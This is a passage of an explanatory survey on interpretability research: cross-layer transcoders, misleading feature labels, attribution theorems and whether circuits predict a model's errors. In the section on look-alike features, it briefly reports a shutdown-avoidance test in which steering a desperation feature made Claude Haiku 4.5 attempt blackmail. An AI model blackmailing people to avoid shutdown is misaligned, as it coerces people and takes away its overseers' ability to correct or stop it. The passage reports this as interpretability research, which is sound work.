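The reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers agreed that testing predictions on new inputs was a good idea, but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and give the same answer for every input. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it does to someone who wants to know whether a model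 worked out "Texas" or recalled a memorised pair.

Another reader objected that a single layer can compute all of XOR, so the missing step might not matter. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps. The same reader thought the licence case showed only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers agreed that the CLT had missed it, but argued that the penalty makes such omissions systematic. One case cannot establish that, and they said they were working on more cases.

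### Features that look alike but act differently

A graph can also mislead when its steps are right but its labels are wrong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two "green" features in a CLT. Both were active on the same word when a model had to name the colour of grass. Similar text activated them most strongly, and both promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

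The researchers could tell the features apart by looking at the later features each one connects to. They ranked these connections by a measure called TWERA, which multiplies the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between two features by how active the first tends to be when the second is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The feature that had no effect connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. The other connected to features for naming colours. The researchers made a prediction from this difference and confirmed it. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the first feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

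They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. In the table, a score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
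|---|---|
| Text examples | 0.457 |
| Text examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Text examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The information usually used to label features was hardly better than guessing, and the later features helped only modestly. The researchers chose these groups because their features looked alike, so the figures do not show how often ordinary labels mislead. But the problem can matter for safety. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, the researchers activated several features related to desperation, and only one made the model attempt blackmail. That feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the other features' connections suggested only discussing it.

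### Readable features in untrained models

A feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied the idea behind randomisation tests for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used its description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar.

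The scores fell almost to chance only in a control experiment that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred. This suggests that even an untrained network passes on information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find features for individual words. Such features are easy to describe and may be faithful to the little that the random network does.

Other results in the study partly answer its concern. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few words. The automated scores don't measure how abstract a feature is, but they did separate trained from random models better when the models were small. Earlier work on one-layer transformers and on models of chess games had also found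 clear differences.

The autoencoder's own training may also affect these scores less than one would hope. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which some autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Neither study tested attribution graphs directly, but both imply that readable labels alone are poor evidence that a graph captures learned computation.

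### Alternatives to cross-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders cannot take the shortcut in the XOR example, because their features write only to their own layer's output. But they can be unfaithful in other ways, since Olah's memorised feature arose in an ordinary one-layer transcoder. In the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders matched the direction of effects about as well as CLTs. Their errors were smaller than those of CLTs one layer after the perturbation, but grew slightly faster in the largest versions.

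Transcoders can recover at least part of a known mechanism. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a test model whose true features were known and found that a transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder.

On ordinary models, much of what transcoders get right may already be visible in the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open per-layer transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies accounted for 58–83% of feature activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was about the same with the neuron copies alone and 0.05 with the remaining features alone.

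Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders for that layer twice, changing only the random starting weights. The two largest, with about a million features each, had only about 22,000 closely matching features. Across all the sizes they tried, the shared features made up 14–30% of feature activity. Two graphs of the same output could therefore contain largely different features just because the transcoders started from different random weights.

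Their evidence on CLTs is preliminary. In two open CLTs, the more a feature wrote to other layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which fits the concern that these connections do not reflect the original computation. But Olah cautions that a good transcoder may not match the Jacobian perfectly. If a concept is spread over several neurons that also represent other things, part of the Jacobian reflects those other things.

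Using the model's own neurons avoids the need for a substitute network. Arora and colleagues, who found small neuron circuits for choosing verb forms, also traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Their software selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

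The Texas step also appeared in a different model without any transcoder, which is good evidence that it is not an artefact of cross-layer transcoders. The method freezes the nonlinear steps when it calculates scores, so the scores are still based on an approximation of the model, but the researchers tested the neurons' effects in the original model. A full circuit also contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

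In tests by Shabalin and Piotrowski, keeping only a layer's most active neurons and correcting the result with a trained linear map gave next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did. But the transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. Transcoders were clearly better at capturing specific phrases. Of 1,500 two-word phrases, 75.6% had a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, while almost none had such a neuron. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features only when strongly active.

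A third approach is to train the replacement to follow the original's steps. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which software can estimate cheaply with random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left\| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \right\|^2$$

In the absolute-value example, the Jacobian-matching penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the other features slightly distorted. A transcoder might also learn to satisfy the penalty by using barely active features to match the Jacobian, without making its mechanism faithful.

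Substitute layers can closely match a model's internal activity without being interchangeable with the original layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests faithfulness by replacing only some layers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, so that original and substitute layers have to work together. When the substitutes were trained without an additional term called the bridging loss, internal activity still matched closely, but output probabilities became much less accurate under partial replacement.

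Other replacements for MLP layers do not necessarily solve this problem. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces each layer with a large set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time. It calls the result faithful, but uses the word to mean accurate reconstruction. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe a closely related method in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* and say that many of their results are incomplete.

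For CLTs, the researchers behind the XOR example propose summing the lengths of a feature's individual decoder vectors, so that writing to 16 layers would count as 16 instead of 4. They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would leave about 400 pairs of layers to connect, compared with more than 3,000 without the limit, and would reduce the compute needed for training. They had not tested either change when they published the proposals. Another researcher tried summing the lengths on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

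## Does explaining one output predict what the model will do next time?

"Next time" can mean that someone sends the same prompt again, changes it slightly, or asks about a new case of the same kind. An attribution is much more useful for predicting the output in some of these cases than in others.

### The same prompt again

A model run twice on the same prompt computes the same logits, apart from small rounding differences, so the attribution stays the same too. Only the random draw of the next token can change. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied gives "basketball" a 65% probability as the next token after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Five draws would therefore all give "basketball" only about 12% of the time. We can calculate this from the probability alone, and an attribution would not improve the estimate.

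In a longer answer, sampling one different token changes the model's input for every token after it, so attributions for the later tokens of the first answer no longer apply to the new answer.

### Changing one word

Suppose two models give "Austin" the following logits relative to "Sacramento" (the numbers are invented):

| Word in the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 7 | 7 |
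| Blank | 2 | 2 |
| "Houston" | 7 | 1 |

Leave-one-out with the blank as baseline gives "Dallas" a score of 5 in both models, although they respond to "Houston" in opposite ways. SHAP with this baseline has the same problem. Every prompt it runs contains either the original word or a blank in each position, so its scores can't depend on what the model does with "Houston".

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result, the one that Arora and colleagues cite from its 2024 journal version. It rests on these assumptions:

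- The attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms.
- The input in question can vary over an interval around its real value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes being asked about. The proof covers continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.
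- The set of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the real input, it must contain a model that behaves that way there and consists of simple linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks can do this.

Inferring behaviour means deciding between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one input moves by up to $\delta$, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of deciding correctly when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

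$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attribution scores and flips a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the real input but have the same attribution. Take a single input with a real value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{11}{9}\,x & \text{if } x \le 0.9 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

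Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so by completeness every such method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. We could also change the score to any other number by changing the function's value at the baseline, without affecting its behaviour near 1. The argument extends to many inputs if we use models that ignore all inputs except one. Linearity and completeness then give that input the same score as before and all the others zero.

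This shows that the methods fail on some models, but not necessarily on every trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted the direction in which the output changed, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The experiments did not include language models.

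### Ways around the theorem

The theorem does not apply if we know that the model is simple. For a linear model, most attribution methods recover the weights, which predict the effect of any change. A limit on how fast the gradient can change also helps. If the gradient is 2 and cannot change by more than 1 per unit of input, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, give or take 0.005.

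Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this condition precise. They call an explanation informative if the set of functions consistent with both the output and the explanation is less complex than the set consistent with the output alone. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones, and gradients are informative for functions with small gradients and little curvature. Their theorems concern tabular data. Nobody can assume a language model is simple, so it is more practical to use their other remedy, in which the provider vouches that an explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, though someone still has to establish that it does.

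Another response is to ask only whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, which plain gradients show correctly. This helps little with text, because replacing a word is not a small change.

SHAP scores from many examples can also be used to test whether an input matters at all, but they can miss an input that does. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function that depends on an input whose SHAP score is zero on every real example. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, and the results there can cancel the input's effect. The paper's fix is to shuffle each column of the data independently and average the absolute scores over the shuffled examples. A small average then guarantees that the input has little effect. For prompts,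 this would mean mixing words from different texts, and it requires many explanations instead of one.

The most direct response is to run the model on the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the change is not specified in advance. Suppose the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of input, and we want to detect whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random changes to one input, the probability of detecting this is

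$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92%. When ten inputs can change together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Checking how the model responds to one particular change takes only one run, for example to see whether it also answers "Austin" for "Houston". An attribution can still help by suggesting which of the many possible changes are worth trying.

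### Circuits that explain successes but not errors

Explanations of a model's internals might predict more, because they describe steps that the model could reuse. Before 2025, most researchers looked for such steps by studying a task instead of a single prompt. They collected many prompts of one kind and searched for a circuit. A circuit is a small set of the model's parts that still does the task when researchers replace the outputs of all the other parts, for example with their averages over other prompts. Anyone can run this smaller model on new prompts. An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, so it predicts nothing about other prompts until someone turns it into a general rule.

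In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether task circuits make the same mistakes as the model. One task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the correct answer is "Sara". Given a choice between the two names, GPT-2 Small picks the wrong one on about 0.9% of such prompts. To find a circuit, they used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time as long as the model's output probabilities hardly change.

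| Examples used to find the circuit | Same answer when GPT-2 is right | Same answer when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| Errors given half of the total weight | 91.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 91.4% | 44.2% |

A rule that always names the right person would score 100% and 0%, so the circuit in the first row describes the task better than it describes GPT-2. Errors are so rare that the circuit still agrees with GPT-2 on about 98% of all prompts, and an overall score would hide the problem. Including more errors lowers overall agreement to about 91% and still leaves most errors unexplained.

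Errors are often close calls, so a slightly inaccurate circuit can easily give a different answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors only with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank on several multiple-choice tasks but remained for every circuit they tested on the name task. The problem is not universal, since one circuit for completing code documentation reproduced 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers.

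The researchers also looked for what was missing from a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads that others had found by hand for the name task. They added 63 pieces, each of them one attention head's output at one position in the prompt. On new prompts, where the model made 225 errors, the share of those errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random pieces of the same kind, the share of errors reproduced reached at most 41%.

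Some of the missing information was about the object being given, which is irrelevant to who receives it. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from words such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the model gave the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. A search for the parts that do a task well can easily discard such influences, because they contribute little to correct answers.

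These circuits consist of attention heads and connections, not transcoder features, so the study doesn't test attribution graphs directly. An attribution graph for one of GPT-2's mistakes would produce the same wrong name, because its error nodes make its output match the model's, but that match doesn't help predict the next mistake.

### The same task in different words

Researchers who describe a task circuit also assume that the model does the task the same way on every prompt. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this on the name task by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. They started from the parts of the model that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, they looked for a small set of earlier signals that, if removed, would stop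 the head from attending to the word in question. They then repeated the search for the heads that produced those signals.

Their 3,000 prompts combined 15 wordings with two orders for the names, one starting with the recipient and the other with the giver. They compared two circuits by the share of parts that appear in both, out of all the parts that appear in either. None of the three models had a single circuit for the task:

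- In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither the order nor the wording separated them cleanly.

Rewording a prompt may therefore leave the mechanism unchanged in one model and alter it in another. Franco and colleagues propose describing each group by its most typical circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. An explanation of one prompt may then apply to its whole group, but researchers have to trace many prompts to find out which ones belong to it. The study covered only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether these circuits would predict mistakes.

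### Predicting wrong answers from the shape of a graph

Attribution graphs can also support predictions without anyone interpreting their features. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that Llama-3 8B answered using retrieved documents. It merges all the features at each token, so its graphs show how strongly tokens influence one another. On three sets of questions, graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections, and influence that was less concentrated on a single token.

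The researchers trained a neural network to tell correct from incorrect answers using the graphs. For each set of questions, they used 500 graphs for training and validation and 500 for testing, half from incorrect answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. As a baseline, they asked Llama whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The graph method's accuracy was 11.53% higher on average. This is probably a relative gain, since elsewhere they describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%.

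Guo and colleagues call the incorrect answers "unfaithful", but their labels come from another language model that judged only whether each answer was correct. An answer that accurately repeats a mistaken document would count as unfaithful, and a correct answer from memory would count as faithful. Self-assessment was also the only baseline, which limits the comparison. The length of a path and the density of connections can depend on the length of the text, so a predictor based on answer length would have been a useful control, as would one based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

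In the graphs, wrong answers seemed to rely too early on the documents and too little on the question. To correct this, the researchers strengthened attention among the question's words and weakened attention to the documents in early layers, then strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions that came with both relevant and irrelevant passages. This gives some support to their reading of the graphs, although they did not compare this intervention with other ways of rescaling attention.

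The method needs an answer to build the graph, so it can only predict whether an existing answer is right. It also learns from hundreds of graphs, so its success doesn't show that a single graph predicts the model's next answer.

### Why features and weights are hard to carry over

A feature that promotes "during" in one graph may not be active the next time Claude 3.5 Haiku writes that word. No single feature was active on all twelve of the "during" prompts discussed earlier.

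The way transcoders learn helps explain this. Suppose the model's activity contains one direction for "during" and another for a historical topic. A transcoder can represent them with two active general features or with one feature for "during" in historical text. Training penalises active features, so it favours the single specific one, and a larger transcoder has room for many such combinations. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature stops activating in some cases that more specific features cover. For example, a feature for US cities can fail to activate for New York and Los Angeles.

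Researchers can instead make the prediction about a supernode, a group of similar features, but this works only if the group includes the features that the new prompt activates.

The fixed weights between features are the same for every text, so they might show what the model does beyond a single prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to interpret. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer numbers, so unrelated features have overlapping directions. In the earlier example of three concepts in two numbers, any two directions have a dot product of −0.5, even if the concepts never occur together. Real transcoders likewise have large weights between features that are never active in the same text. These weights are called interference, and they don't affect the model's behaviour.

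TWERA, which combines these weights with how often features are active together, removes much of the interference but also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are almost never active together, so their TWERA value is close to zero however strong the connection is.

The fixed weights also leave out effects that pass through attention. These effects depend on where the model attends in each text, and a complete account would need separate weights for every attention head and for combinations of heads.

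On a narrow task, the weights can still be readable. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for a number ending in 5. This extends the explanation of 36 + 59 to sums the original graph did not cover, such as 27 + 48.

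### Counting the hits

One can test whether an explanation generalises by using it to make predictions. For the Dallas prompt, the procedure could look like this:

1. Write the explanation as a rule, along with a rival. The rule might be that the model works out the state and then names its capital, and the rival that it recalls memorised pairs of cities and capitals.
2. Collect new prompts before running the model. Change the city, the wording and the order of the sentence, and add irrelevant details. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, uses varied prompts in a similar way to group features.
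3. Include cases where the rule and its rival disagree. If the model wrongly places Spokane in Oregon when asked for the state, the rule predicts "Salem". A memorised pair could still produce "Olympia", the correct capital.
4. Write down a prediction for every prompt, run the model and count the hits. If the software draws tokens at random, compare the predictions with the most probable answer.
5. Make a second set of predictions without using the explanation, such as always predicting the correct capital.
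6. Count the hits separately for the model's right and wrong answers, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for circuits.

With invented results for 100 prompts, the count might be:

| Source of the predictions | Hits on 90 right answers | Hits on 10 wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the correct capital | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| The explanation | 88 | 6 | 94 |

Knowing the capitals is enough to predict 90 outputs correctly, so a total of 94 is only a small improvement. The six errors that the explanation predicted are better evidence for it, but ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the hit rate on errors runs from 26% to 88%. A serious test would need more prompts that the model gets wrong.

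An attribution graph can also be used to predict the effects of interventions. For example, one could predict that suppressing the Texas features found on the Dallas prompt will change the answer for Houston and El Paso, but not for Oakland. If the answer for Houston stays the same, the model may use a different mechanism there, or the transcoder may have split "Texas" into several features. A new graph for the Houston prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.
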